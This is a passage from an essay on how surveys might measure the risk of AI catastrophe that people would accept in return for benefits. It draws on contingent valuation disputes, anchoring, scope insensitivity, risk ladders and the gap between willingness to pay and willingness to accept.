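In the simple model, age hardly matters. Someone with five years left has a cutoff of 99.6%, and someone with 60 years left has a cutoff of 96%. But their interests diverge when waiting is possible. If the risk falls by 10% of its current level each year, and each person's yearly chance of death is constant, the person with five years left should want to launch once the risk is below 65%, while the person with 60 years left should wait until it reaches 13%.

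Bostrom accepts this and argues that people who are old, ill or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch. Giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore bring the date forward. An old woman might want to wait for her grandchildren's sake, but he replies that young people also love their parents and grandparents, so such concerns may roughly cancel out. This reply seems hasty, because parents may be willing to take less risk for themselves than their children would want them to, or more, and only evidence could show which is more common.

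Others may feel that 70 or 80 years is a full life. If years beyond that have little value, the old have less to gain from AI, while the young still have a great deal to lose. Bostrom suspects this view comes from the poor health and loneliness that now often come with old age. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. Most of them evidently valued extra time highly even in poor health, though the study was about months rather than centuries.

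### Putting the trade to the public

A survey could replace several of these assumptions with people's own choices. For example, an interviewer could describe two futures to a 50-year-old man who has a 20% chance of dying in the next 20 years. In the first, nobody builds advanced AI and his risk stays at 20%. In the second, AI medicine cuts his risk to 10%, but there is also a chance, x, that AI kills everyone during those 20 years. The interviewer would change x until the man finds the two futures equally good.

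If he cares only about surviving the 20 years, he should be indifferent when

(1 − x) × 90% = 80%

or when x is about 11%. A woman of 30 with a 4% risk, which AI would also halve, should stop at about 2%. If both stop at 1%, their own chances of survival probably have little to do with their answers.

People of different ages also differ in many other ways, so the researchers should also vary the benefit at random among people of the same age. For some, AI might cut the risk of death by a quarter, and for others by three-quarters. They should also vary the first value of x, in case people give answers close to the first number they see. The questions should make clear whether everyone receives the medicine and whether refusing AI means never having it or waiting for a safer version.

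Another random group could consider a medical treatment that brings the same benefit but has a chance x of killing only the patient. If people accept an 11% risk from the treatment but only 1% from AI, they can evidently trade one risk of death for another, and something about the shared risk from AI makes them more cautious, perhaps concern for other people or distrust of AI. If they refuse both at 1%, they may be generally reluctant to gamble with their lives.

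Neither Bostrom nor Häggström cites a survey of this kind. The Australian question about 20 more years of life comes close, but its published result covers only one offer.

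## The case that survey numbers are not preferences

Researchers who ask people what risk of AI catastrophe they would accept assume that people already have an answer, which sceptics doubt. Few people have ever considered what chance of human extinction they would take for 20 more years of life, so they have no figure in mind. When asked, they come up with one in a few seconds, based on how they feel about AI, what they were just thinking about, and any numbers in the question. A different question would have led them to another figure, and neither figure would be their true preference.

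Psychologists call these constructed preferences. Fischhoff, who had asked Oregonians in 1978 what risks they would accept, subtitled a 1991 article "Is There Anything in There?" Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, cite it among several works implying that people have no preferences in the economist's sense, which is a ranking of outcomes that stays the same however the outcomes are described or the question is asked. The definition of p* needs such a ranking, because if a person's utilities change with the wording, the indifference formula has no single solution.

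This objection goes further than saying that surveys are inaccurate. If a bathroom scale always reads two kilos too high, its owner can subtract two kilos to get their true weight. But if people have no underlying p*, researchers have no true value to correct their figures towards.

### The *Exxon Valdez* and the NOAA panel

Economists argued over this for decades after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. By one estimate, the spill cost only about $4 million in lost recreation. But many Americans who would never visit Prince William Sound minded the damage, and losses of that kind don't show up in what people buy. The state of Alaska therefore paid for a contingent valuation survey, which put the American public's willingness to pay to avoid a similar spill at about $3 billion. Carson, who worked on the survey, recounts in *Contingent Valuation: A Practical Alternative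 when Prices Aren't Available* (2012) that Exxon saw the results and settled for roughly that amount. The match is loose, because only about $1 billion of the settlement was for damage to natural resources.

Exxon then held a conference to present research it had sponsored, which concluded that contingent valuation was unreliable. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which had to write rules for assessing the damage from oil spills, asked a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow whether the method was reliable. Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993), in *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, took the criticisms seriously. If people paid what they offered for each environmental programme, the total could exceed their income. Some respondents seemed to be expressing approval of a good cause, or enjoying the "warm glow" of giving, rather than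 valuing the programme in question. Even so, the panel concluded that a well-conducted survey could be reliable enough for a court to use as a starting point.

The panel set strict conditions. Researchers should draw a random sample, preferably interview people face to face, describe the programme accurately, remind respondents what else they could do with the money, and ask for a yes or no vote at a stated cost. It rejected open-ended questions such as "What is the largest amount you would be willing to pay?", because people rarely have to put a figure on a public good and trivial details could sway their answers. By the same reasoning, researchers should not ask people outright for their p*. The Australian gamble, with its stated risk of 1%, is closer to what the panel wanted.

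The panel also put the burden of proof on the survey's designers and listed five faults that would make the findings unreliable, each of which could easily occur in a survey about AI.

| Fault in an oil-spill survey | A similar fault in an AI survey |
|---|---|
| Many people skip the survey or the main question | People drop out when they reach the word "extinction" |
| Answers respond too little to the scale of the damage | About as many people accept a 10% risk as a 1% risk |
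| Respondents do not understand the task | They treat 1% and 0.1% as the same thing |
| Respondents do not believe nature will recover as described | They do not believe that the risk is 1%, or that AI will add 20 years to their lives |
| Respondents do not explain their votes by the programme's cost or value | They refuse because they dislike technology companies |

### "From Dubious to Hopeless"

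In *Contingent Valuation: Is Some Number Better than No Number?* (1994), the economists Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman rejected even this cautious approval. They argued that without market outcomes for comparison, survey answers must at least be consistent with each other. They proposed an adding-up test for a programme with two parts. The amount people would pay for both parts together should equal the amount they would pay for the first, plus the amount they would pay for the second once they had the first (with an allowance for the money already spent). Diamond and Hausman knew of no survey that had passed. They thought the problem was that respondents lacked preferences, which a better questionnaire could not fix.

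The same test works for acceptable risk. Let p₁ be the highest risk a person would take to solve climate change, and p₂ the highest risk she would take for 20 more years of life in a world that had already solved it. If she took the two gambles one after the other, she would have to survive both. She is indifferent at each step, so she should also be indifferent to a single gamble for both benefits with the same overall chance of survival:

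1 − p(both) = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂)

Someone who would accept a 1% risk of AI catastrophe for each of two benefits should accept 1.99% for both together. Researchers could test this by asking one random group about the first benefit, another about the second, and a third about both. If the typical answer were 1% in all three groups, people would probably be saying that a small risk seems tolerable for something good, whatever it is.

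Hausman expects results like that. In *Contingent Valuation: From Dubious to Hopeless* (2012), he writes that respondents are often "essentially inventing their answers on the fly". He predicts that people would offer little more to save both Prince William Sound and a fictitious Prince Andrew Sound than to save either one. He complains that whenever a study fails a test, proponents dismiss it as poor practice and run another study. He would give such surveys no weight in public decisions until they pass these tests. Until then, officials could work out the cost of restoring the environment, and Congress could decide the rest.

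The dispute has not ended. Haab, Interis and colleagues (2013) replied in *From Hopeless to Curious?* that the evidence did not justify dismissing the method. Whitehead (2024) was still arguing with three critics about an adding-up test they had published in 2015. He conceded one mistake but disputed 11 other alleged ones.

Hausman's alternatives are less helpful for AI. Nobody can estimate the cost of restoring humanity after extinction. Legislators can decide without a survey of acceptable risk, but they will still see polls on pausing AI, most of which are much cruder than the surveys he criticises. His argument is a good reason not to put a figure such as 1% into law, but a weaker reason to stop surveying people.

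### Money as a way of expressing an attitude

Kahneman and colleagues think survey respondents are expressing attitudes, not reporting preferences. An attitude is a degree of liking or disliking, and people can express it with a frown, a rating, a donation or a sum of money. On this view, someone who says she would pay $50 to protect falcons is telling the interviewer that she cares about falcons quite a lot, and she puts it in dollars because the interviewer asked for dollars.

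In one study, 1,441 visitors to a San Francisco museum considered up to 19 of 37 public problems. Some said what they would pay for a solution. Others rated the problem's importance, their political support for acting, or the satisfaction they would get from contributing. The problems ranked in much the same order on all four measures. The correlations were between 0.76 and 0.87, nearly as high as possible given that each measure's reliability was 0.85 to 0.90.

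This result alone does not favour the sceptics, because economists would also expect people to pay more for things they consider more important. Kahneman and Ritov also paired environmental problems with threats to public health. When people valued each problem separately, only 41% of those who gave different amounts offered more for the health problem. When others had to choose which of the two programmes to keep, 66% of their choices favoured health. This reversal is harder to explain if people have a stable ranking. People asked only about coral reefs seem to compare them with other environmental problems, and to think of human illness only when the question mentions it. Someone asked about the risk from AI might likewise compare it with flying, nuclear war or her phone, and her answer could depend on which of these came to mind.

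Numbers in the question also affect people's answers. In another study with museum visitors, people first said whether they would pay a particular amount to save 50,000 seabirds a year, and then stated the most they would pay. Those first asked about $5 offered $20 on average, while those asked about $400 offered $143. Psychologists call this anchoring. It also affected people's guesses about the height of the tallest redwood, so it can't be a tactic respondents use to influence policy.

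Anchoring is a problem for the yes-or-no format that the NOAA panel preferred. Across the study's five questions, about 4% of people who answered without an anchor gave a figure above the highest anchor. But when researchers named that anchor, 22% said the right figure was higher. If the same thing happens with AI, asking whether people would accept a 10% risk may make 10% seem less outlandish. A survey that asked different groups about different levels of risk would then make the public look more tolerant than it is, and measured acceptance would fall too slowly as the risk rose.

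Kahneman and colleagues also found that dollar answers were much noisier than ratings. Differences between the problems explained only 4% of the variation in dollar answers, compared with 8% to 16% for ratings. Much of the rest came from people using the dollar scale differently, so that one person's "a lot" was $20 and another's was $500. Probabilities may be worse, because two people who both mean "only a tiny risk" could write 1% and 0.0001%. An economist would then conclude that one of them accepts 10,000 times as much risk as the other.

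### People who refuse the question

Some respondents object to the choice itself. Arrow and colleagues list reasons why a person who values a clean coast might still vote against paying for it. She may think that the plan won't work, that it divides the cost unfairly, or that the oil company should pay. Analysts call these protest answers and often remove them before calculating an average, on the grounds that they don't measure how much the person values the coast.

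Protest answers are likely to be common in surveys about AI. One woman may refuse a 1% risk because she thinks no company has the right to gamble with everyone's life, though she would accept the same odds from an operation she had chosen. Another may refuse because she thinks it wrong to trade any chance of extinction for personal benefits. Although both give the same answer, it shows a p* of zero only for the second woman. The first is objecting to who decides, so her p* could be almost anything.

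How analysts treat such people can change the result. Suppose 50 out of 100 respondents refuse a 1% risk, and 25 of those 50 refuse because they object to a company imposing it. If the analyst keeps everyone, the median p* is about 1%. If the analyst drops the 25, only a third of the remaining 75 refuse, and the median rises above 1%. If the analyst also drops ten people who accepted only because they think AI is inevitable, the share who refuse goes back up to 38%. To identify these respondents, researchers have to ask people why they answered as they did, which the NOAA panel recommended after every yes or no answer.

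Arrow and colleagues warned that if analysts remove too many problematic answers, the remaining sample may consist of interested "quasi-experts". With AI, a government also needs to know whether people think anyone may impose this risk on the public, and dropping protesters removes their views on that from the result. It would be better to publish the figures with and without protesters.

Survey estimates also depend on how researchers treat undecided people. On most attitude questions, close to a quarter of respondents choose "don't know" if the survey offers it but pick a side if it doesn't. Researchers who put a monetary value on the environment usually count "don't know" as a no, which lowers the estimate and so favours the polluter. Applied to the Australian gamble, the same rule would lower the acceptable risk and favour caution, but applied to a question about paying for AI safety,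 it would make safety look less valuable.

### The defenders' reply

Carson's main reply is that people also make up many of their market choices on the spot. Car dealers routinely sell extras to customers who had not planned to buy them. In one experiment, students failed an adding-up test with coffee and pizza, which they bought regularly. Carson thinks such failures show only that simple economic theory describes people badly, both in surveys and in shops. If they proved that people have no preferences, economists would also have to stop drawing conclusions from what people buy.

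He also argues that critics often attack poor surveys. The questionnaire for the *Exxon Valdez* study ran to 39 pages, plus maps, photographs and cards. In a good survey, respondents believe the government may act on their answers and could make them pay, so they have a reason to answer carefully and truthfully. Carson and his co-authors compared survey estimates with values inferred from behaviour, such as spending on trips to a fishing site. Across 83 studies, the survey estimates averaged 89% of the behavioural ones. *Contemporary guidance for stated preference studies* (Johnston and colleagues, 2017) draws on two decades of further research and extends the NOAA panel's advice to choice experiments and to questions about health.

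This is a good defence of careful surveys about fishing, but a weaker one of surveys about AI. The 83 studies concern goods for which people's behaviour gives some evidence of their preferences, but no behaviour shows what risk of extinction they would accept. Carson also concedes that surveys tend to run into problems with low-probability risks and with programmes that provide several benefits at once. The Australian gamble has both features, since it combines a 1% risk with two benefits.

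The main alternative to surveys is to infer preferences from market data, such as the wages behind Jones's models. These data have the same flaw as survey answers if workers construct their preferences when they choose a job. But practice may turn workers' and shoppers' hasty choices into something more like stable preferences, and nobody gets practice choosing how much extinction risk to accept.

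### What good design can and can't fix

Researchers can fix some of these problems. A precise description stops people from imagining different catastrophes. Diagrams can help them understand small probabilities, and a sealed ballot reduces the pressure to please an interviewer. An explicit "don't know" option lets people without a view say so. Asking about several risks together helps people make comparisons they would otherwise miss, though the researcher must choose which risks to include.

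Anchoring and dependence on context are harder to remove. Kahneman and colleagues consider them unavoidable results of how people judge things, and the evidence from redwoods and jury awards supports this view. Researchers can at least measure these effects by randomly varying the anchor and the comparisons. The median p* would still be useful if it stayed between 0.5% and 2% under all of these variations, but if it ranged from 0.01% to 20%, the sceptics would be right for practical purposes.

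AI makes three further problems worse. The offer is very unfamiliar. It is also morally charged, because accepting the gamble means accepting it for other people's children. And the possible loss is hard to judge. In a survey about oil spills, a respondent who votes yes expects to have less money afterwards and can imagine what she would go without. In the AI gamble, she loses something only if the catastrophe happens, and then she loses her life. She has never experienced a loss like that and can't ask anyone who has.

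Many surveys about AI have flaws that could have been fixed. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 44 papers that used public surveys on AI in general. Of these, 38 did not report testing their materials beforehand, a step the NOAA panel had considered essential. Tahaei and colleagues also ran a pilot survey of 300 people in six countries and discarded 12 responses that seemed to come from an AI system or the internet rather than from the respondents' own preferences.

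### Giving people time to decide

Tahaei and colleagues also object that respondents have no say in which questions researchers ask or how researchers use the answers. They want researchers to design surveys together with the people affected. In a survey about acceptable risk, those people might refuse to choose between a 1% risk and no AI at all, and ask to add slower development or a binding vote as options. Respondents could then choose some of the answers that analysts now discard as protests.

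A deliberative panel goes further by having a randomly chosen group meet for several days, question experts who disagree with each other, and discuss the choice before deciding. If people have to construct a preference anyway, it seems sensible to give them good materials and enough time. Kahneman and colleagues agree that decisions tend to be more stable when people take more into account.

Extra time may not be enough. In one study they describe, 190 people spent two two-hour sessions on detailed surveys about five environmental issues, and their dollar answers still ranked the issues much as their ratings did. These people did not discuss the issues as a group, however. Small panels may also disagree with one another. When researchers simulated juries by combining the separate awards of 12 people, two such juries' rankings of a set of legal cases had a correlation of only 0.42. The correlation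 was 0.89 with about 107 people in each group. A government could therefore learn very little from a single panel of 12 that settled on a p* of 2%.

Unlike a poll, a deliberative panel estimates what the public would think after several days of study. Its results may be more useful than a poll's for setting policy, but less useful for predicting how people would vote next month.

The best test would be to run many panels at once, with the same experts and the same benefits. Half could start by discussing a 0.1% risk of extinction and half a 10% risk. If both groups ended near the same figure, deliberation would have produced something that could fairly be called a preference. If they ended far apart, the first number people heard would still be influencing their answers, even after several days of discussion.

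## Whether answers respond to the size of the risk

If as many people would accept a 1% risk of AI catastrophe as would accept a 0.01% risk, their answers probably don't measure a trade-off between risk and benefit. Defenders and critics of surveys largely agree on this test but disagree about how often people fail it and why.

Economic theory predicts that willingness to pay (WTP) to remove a small risk of death rises nearly in proportion to the risk. The woman in the earlier illustration, who has log utility and whose life is worth ten times her lifetime consumption, would give up 0.1% of that consumption to remove a 0.01% risk and 9.5% to remove a 1% risk. A reduction 100 times as large is worth 95 times as much to her. Her WTP falls well short of proportional only for large risks, such as 10%, when she starts to run out of money.

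The theory predicts less about yes-or-no questions on acceptable risk. Someone with a p* of 5% should accept both a 0.01% risk and a 1% risk, so giving the same answer to both is reasonable. Across a population, the share who accept has to be lower at 1% than at 0.01% only if some people have a p* between the two. It would be strange if nobody did, but it is possible, as in the earlier example of a country where half the people refuse any risk and the other half would accept 30%. Equal acceptance at both levels is therefore a reason to suspect that the answers are meaningless, but it doesn't prove that they are.

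### Birds and oil

The best-known failure involves numbers of birds rather than probabilities. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, Exxon hired Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues to examine contingent valuation. For *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), they asked visitors to two shopping malls what they would pay for wire nets over ponds of waste oil, where migrating ducks and geese land and die. One group read that the nets would prevent 2,000 deaths a year, another 20,000, and a third 200,000. The questionnaires were otherwise identical.

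The mean offers were $80, $78 and $88, and the median was $25 in all three groups. With about 285 people in each group, the study could have missed a small rise, but not a tenfold one. One statistical model estimated a mean of $123 for 200,000 birds, compared with about $80 for the smaller numbers, but it fitted the data less well. Even if that estimate were right, 50% more money for 100 times as many birds would be a very weak response.

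In a second experiment, Desvousges and colleagues asked some people what they would pay to reduce the harm from small oil spills, and others what they would pay to reduce the harm from spills of all sizes. People would pay less on average for the broader reduction, with a mean of $95 for all spills and $144 for small spills only.

Exxon had an obvious interest in these results, but Kevin Boyle, an economist on the team, later wrote that the company did not influence the choice of topics or how the team studied them. It seems more likely that most respondents were expressing an attitude to dying birds, as Kahneman and colleagues would expect, than that they cared about the species and thought none of the three death tolls threatened it. The second explanation would make their answers reasonable, but people who thought the nets would make no significant difference to the waterfowl population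 did not offer detectably less than others did.

### Small risks of death

Surveys about personal safety come closer to the AI question because they vary a probability. EPA's *Valuing Health for Environmental Policy with Special Emphasis on Children's Health Issues* (1999), a collection of workshop papers, summarizes a survey on air bags by the Harvard researchers James Hammitt and John Graham. Respondents would pay only 23% more for a risk reduction that was twice as large and, in another comparison, 6% more for one that was 50% larger. Almost a third of them did not know that 5 in 100,000 is smaller than 1 in 10,000, so some could not have given a sensible answer even if they knew what their safety was worth to them.

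The same summary describes a 1985 British survey in which people would pay about as much to cut the risk of dying on a bus trip by 1 in 100,000 as by 7 in 100,000. *Valuation of Risks to Human Health Insensitivity to Magnitude?* (Hammitt, Graham and Corso, 1999) reports a later telephone survey of about 1,000 Americans. It found no difference in WTP for safer food between two groups, although one group read about a risk reduction ten times as large as the other's. Surveys in Taiwan similarly found that WTP did not respond to the size of the reduction.

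In the telephone survey, interviewers also asked the question in reverse, giving respondents the price of a car safety device and asking how large a risk reduction they would need before buying it. Respondents required significantly larger reductions when the price was higher. Among those who felt very confident in their answers, the required reduction rose roughly in proportion to the price, while less confident respondents sometimes adjusted too little and sometimes too much.

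This is encouraging for research on p*, because a question about p* also fixes one side of the trade and asks for a probability. It also suggests that researchers could easily improve their surveys by asking people how sure they are of their answers and reporting the confident answers separately, though confident people may differ from the rest of the public in other ways.

### Ladders and dots

People may respond to probabilities better when these are shown visually. Corso, Hammitt and Graham (2001), in *Valuing Mortality-Risk Reduction*, recruited Americans by telephone, sent most of them a visual aid by post, and called back to ask what they would pay for a side-impact air bag. The air bag would cut the yearly risk of dying in a crash to 1.5 in 10,000, from 2.5 in 10,000 for some respondents and from 2 in 10,000 for others. The first reduction is twice as large, so people should pay almost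 twice as much for it.

Two of the visual aids were risk ladders, which showed higher risks on higher rungs and marked familiar dangers, such as lightning, for comparison. One ladder had a linear scale and the other a logarithmic scale, on which each step up multiplies the risk by the same factor. The third aid was a large sheet with 25,000 dots. EPA's workshop papers give preliminary results from 1,104 interviews. The last column of the table extends these results to a hundredfold difference in risk, on the bold assumption that people would keep responding at the same rate.

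| Visual aid | WTP for the doubled reduction, as a multiple of WTP for the smaller one | Multiple for a hundredfold larger reduction, at the same rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.10 | 1.9 |
| Linear ladder | 1.37 | 8 |
| Logarithmic ladder | 1.65 | 28 |
| Dots | 1.92 | 77 |

In the published analysis, Corso and colleagues found that people given any of the three aids would pay more for the larger risk reduction, while people without an aid showed no clear response to its size. Only the groups given the dots or the logarithmic ladder gave answers consistent with willingness to pay rising in proportion to the reduction.

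This is good evidence that some insensitivity comes from poor communication rather than a lack of preferences. The evidence that dots are the best aid is weaker. With about 275 people in each group, the true multiple could plausibly be from 1.3 to 2.9 for the dots and from 0.75 to 1.6 for no aid, so the ranges overlap.

A sheet of 10,000 dots would be convenient for a survey about AI, because one coloured dot would show a 0.01% risk and 100 would show 1%. Each dot would have to stand for a possible future, rather than for a person as it can in a question about car crashes, because in an extinction either everyone dies or nobody does. Unless the survey explains this, a respondent who sees one coloured dot might picture one death in a town of 10,000.

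### Dread, hope and small probabilities

A clear picture won't help much if people hardly consider the probability. Probability neglect means reacting to how bad an outcome is while giving little weight to how likely it is. The best-known experiments on how emotion affects the use of probabilities are in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (Rottenstreich and Hsee, 2001). They compared prizes that stir feelings, such as a kiss from a film star, with prizes that don't, such as cash. People preferred the less emotional prize when they were certain to get whichever they chose, but the more emotional one when they had only a small chance of getting it.

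Standard theories can't easily explain this reversal. If both chances fall from 100% to 1%, the value of each prize should shrink by the same factor, so people should still prefer the same prize. Rottenstreich and Hsee conclude that people are less sensitive to changes in probability when the outcome is emotional. In *Risk as Feelings*, Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001) propose a more general explanation, that people respond to risks partly through what they feel when they choose, not only by calculating likely consequences. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in 2002 that strong feelings can make people focus on the worst case and almost ignore its probability, which leads them to demand laws against very unlikely dangers.

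A woman who imagines her children dying in an AI catastrophe may feel much the same dread whether the risk is 0.01% or 1%. She would refuse both risks, so a survey would put her p* close to zero. Neglecting probability can also make people look too tolerant of risk. A man who hopes AI will cure his daughter's illness might accept a 10% risk as readily as a 1% risk because he is thinking about the cure.

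The evidence that emotion has this effect is mixed. In *A shocking experiment* (2007), people chose between lotteries that carried a risk of real electric shocks, and they treated the probabilities of a shock much as people in earlier studies had treated the probabilities of losing money. A laboratory shock is a poor substitute for the death of everyone, so neither experiment shows how strongly people neglect the probability of extinction.

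Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose between gambles, describes a milder distortion. People do take small probabilities into account, but they treat them as larger than they are. In the version from 1992, a probability p of a loss has the weight

w(p) = p^0.69 / [p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69]^(1/0.69)

| Stated probability | Weight in the decision | Overweighted by a factor of |
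|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.17% | 17 |
| 0.1% | 0.84% | 8 |
| 1% | 4.0% | 4 |
| 10% | 17% | 1.7 |

The formula comes from choices about modest sums of money, so the figure for 0.01% is an extrapolation. It still shows how overweighting small risks differs from neglecting their size. A person who followed the formula would give a 1% risk 23 times the weight of a 0.01% risk, which is less than the 100-fold difference in probability but still a large difference.

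Overweighting lowers p*. Suppose a person gives the catastrophe a weight of w(p) and the good outcome a weight of 1 − w(p). If her utilities alone would imply a p* of 9%, as in the illustration with γ = 2, she will refuse any risk above about 3.6%. For the woman whose years of life implied a p* of 33%, the cutoff falls only to about 31%. Overweighting could therefore explain why someone refuses a 1% risk when her utilities alone would justify up to 4%, but not when her gains would justify a risk of one in three.

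Scope insensitivity means that people's answers barely change with the size of the risk, whatever the cause. People may neglect probabilities, be unable to read fractions, or only be expressing an attitude. Scope insensitivity can push p* up or down, depending on the risk researchers offer. If half of all respondents would accept any risk from 0.01% to 10%, and the other half would refuse any risk, researchers who offer 0.01% will report a median p* of about 0.01%, and those who offer 10% will report one 1,000 times as high.

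### Several risks at once

A respondent might fail these tests because she has no settled preference, or because she has one but handles the numbers badly. An experiment by Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, helps to separate these explanations because it gave participants the goal of minimising the chance that any of three independent disasters would happen. Participants had to divide $100 million among projects against the disasters.

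Humanity has to survive all three, so its overall chance is the three chances of survival multiplied together. This makes it more valuable to work on a disaster that humanity is unlikely to survive. If there are two disasters, with survival chances of 4% and 40%, the overall chance is 1.6%. Raising the 4% to 9% brings the overall chance to 3.6%. Raising the 40% to 80% brings it to only 3.2%, even though this is an increase of 40 percentage points rather than five. The best policy gives the most money to the disasters with the lowest ratio of survival chance to the improvement the money would make in that chance.

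The analysis covered 2,072 Americans who passed an attention check. They gave more money to projects where it would do more good, but they divided it too evenly and paid too little attention to the existing chance of survival. Elga and colleagues fitted the same simple rule to the participants' choices and to the best possible choices. The weight on the chance of survival was nearly four times as large in the fit to the best choices as in the fit to the participants' choices, while the weight on how much the money would help was only about 25% larger.

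In one version, participants read the factor by which each project would multiply the chance of surviving a disaster, which in principle made the projects easier to compare. Their choices were no better, and 59% failed the attention check, compared with about a third in the other versions.

A reader of Elga's forum post *Research people do not allocate enough resources to risks* objected that multiplying survival chances matters little when the risks are small, and the arithmetic supports this. If humanity's chances of surviving two disasters are 90% and 99%, an extra percentage point on the first is worth only 1.1 times as much as an extra point on the second. If the chances are 4% and 40%, it is worth ten times as much. The experiment used survival chances from 1% to 99%, so it is better evidence of how people handle probabilities than of how badly governments would divide a real budget.

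It does show that people can underuse a probability even when the goal is clear and there is a correct answer. So insensitive answers don't prove that people lack preferences. Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision makers complete plans, each labelled with its effect on the total risk. A survey about AI could similarly state humanity's overall chance of surviving the century with AI and without it, so that respondents don't have to combine the risk from AI with the risks from pandemics and nuclear war.

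### When the same answer is reasonable

Some people may refuse any risk of extinction because they believe nobody should gamble with humanity for wealth or longer lives. They would understand the difference between a 0.01% risk and a 10% risk but refuse both. Their answers would accurately reflect a moral limit, though an economist might call them insensitive to the size of the risk.

Such a limit is hard to set at exactly zero. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that almost nobody would tolerate a one-in-ten risk of catastrophe from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. People do accept all three when the danger is low enough. Doing without AI might also leave humanity slightly more exposed to some other disaster, so that neither choice would be free of risk. Many people who say "never" probably mean "not at any level you are likely to offer me". Their limit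 might be one in a million, which a survey that only went down to 0.01% would not detect.

People can also give similar answers to very different stated risks because they don't believe the figures. Suppose a respondent privately puts the risk at 5% and gives equal weight to her own estimate and the survey's. If the survey states 0.01%, she will act on about 2.5%, and if it states 1%, she will act on 3%. The stated risks differ by a factor of 100, but the risks she acts on differ by only about 20%, even though she has read the question carefully and has a definite p*. Researchers can detect this by asking people afterwards what they think the risk is.

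### A test for AI

The most direct test is a split sample like the one described earlier, in which four groups see the same benefits but an extinction risk of 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% or 10%. A fifth group would see the same benefits with no risk, which would help separate moral limits from general attitudes to AI. The invented figures below show the share of people who might accept under each of three explanations.

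| Stated risk of extinction | People weigh the risk against the benefits | People express a general attitude to AI | Many people refuse any risk on principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 55% | 85% |
| 0.01% | 80% | 54% | 45% |
| 0.1% | 70% | 53% | 44% |
| 1% | 50% | 52% | 43% |
| 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% |

The three explanations are almost impossible to tell apart at 1% alone, but they look very different across the whole range of risks. In the first case, researchers could use the fall in acceptance at each step to estimate how p* varies, but in the second they couldn't. In the third, acceptance drops sharply as soon as there is any risk and then hardly changes. A moral limit would produce this pattern, but so would dread combined with probability neglect, so researchers would also have to ask people why they refused.

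With 500 people in each group, a difference of more than about six percentage points would be unlikely to arise by chance. Showing the dots to half of each group could help reveal whether a weak response reflects trouble understanding the numbers. To limit anchoring, every group could see all four figures on a risk ladder before learning which one applied to its own offer.

The Australian survey and the online vote described earlier, *Should we build ASI*, both state odds, but each gives everyone the same figure, 1% in the survey and 10% in the vote. We therefore don't know whether the half of Australians who refused a 1% risk would have accepted a smaller one. Nearly as many might well have refused a 0.1% risk, given how people without visual aids responded in the air bag surveys. If so, the median p* of about 1% would reflect the figure the researchers chose more than the risk Australians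 are willing to accept.

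## Paying to avoid the risk or being paid to accept it

Even someone who handles probabilities perfectly can put very different values on the same risk, depending on whether she already faces it or starts out safe.

Suppose a woman has lifetime wealth of $1 million. Her utility is 10 + ln(wealth in millions) while she is alive and zero if she dies, so it is now exactly 10. If she already faces a risk p of dying, her willingness to pay (WTP) is the payment that would leave her no better or worse off once the risk was gone:

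10 + ln(1 − WTP) = (1 − p) × 10

If she starts out safe, her willingness to accept (WTA) is the sum that would just make the risk worth taking:

(1 − p) × [10 + ln(1 + WTA)] = 10

The solutions, in millions of dollars, are WTP = 1 − e^(−10p) and WTA = e^(10p / (1 − p)) − 1. The last column of the table gives WTA for a bounded utility function, 10 + (1 − 1/wealth), which never exceeds 11.

| Risk of death | WTP to remove it | WTA to take it on | WTA / WTP | WTA with bounded utility |
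|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $1,000 | $1,001 | 1.0 | $1,001 |
| 1% | $95,000 | $106,000 | 1.1 | $112,000 |
| 10% | $632,000 | $2.04 million | 3.2 | No sum is enough |
| 50% | $993,000 | $22 billion | 22,000 | No sum is enough |

The two figures differ because she can't pay more than she owns but can ask for any amount. Avoiding a 10% risk is worth one unit of utility to her, which is what she would lose by giving up 63% of her wealth. Compensation for accepting the risk has to add slightly more, 1.11 units, because she has only a 90% chance of living to spend it. Extra dollars are also worth less to her the more she has, so adding 1.11 units requires tripling her wealth. Linnerooth (1982), in *Murdering Statistical Lives . . . ?*, calls money and survival complementary goods, because money is useful only to someone who is alive.

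With bounded utility, her p* has the same 9% ceiling as in the earlier illustration with γ = 2. She would take a 9% risk for $90 million, but no amount of money would persuade her to take a 10% risk. If she already faced that 10% risk, she would pay only $500,000 to remove it.

Economists once expected WTP and WTA to be close for most goods. *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Hanemann, 1991) showed that standard theory allows a large gap when a good has few substitutes, and being alive has none. *Willingness To Pay and Willingness To Accept* (Amiran and Hagen, 2003) added that the gap can be infinite even when money is a partial substitute, provided there is a limit to what money can make up for, as there is with the bounded function.

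The gap between WTP and WTA also depends on how much money a person can draw on. Hammitt (2020), in *Valuing mortality risk in the time of COVID-19*, calculates that a household with $60,000 would pay $48,600 to remove a 1-in-100 risk of death. He finds this implausible because similar households spend about $54,000 a year in total. Using his formula to calculate WTA for the same risk gives about $255,000, about five times the WTP. The gap at 1% is much smaller in the table because the woman can draw on a lifetime's wealth.

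### Why p* should not depend on the starting point

The woman's preferences are consistent. Suppose AI would raise her wealth to $3.04 million but carry a 10% risk of killing her. With log utility, she is indifferent between that world and a safe one in which she has $1 million. If she already lived in the AI world, she would pay up to $2.04 million of her $3.04 million for safety. The gap in the table arises because both questions start her with $1 million, so they compare different pairs of worlds.

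p* compares a complete world with AI to one without it, so standard theory gives the same p* whichever world a person starts in. Hammitt (2015), in *Implications of the WTP–WTA Disparity for Benefit–Cost Analysis*, makes the general point that when a policy's benefits and costs fall on the same people, their preference for it can't depend on whether they measure those effects by willingness to pay or willingness to accept. If survey respondents accept a higher risk when AI already exists than when someone proposes to build it, wealth and the declining marginal value of money can't explain the difference.

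### Mugs, sandwiches and safety

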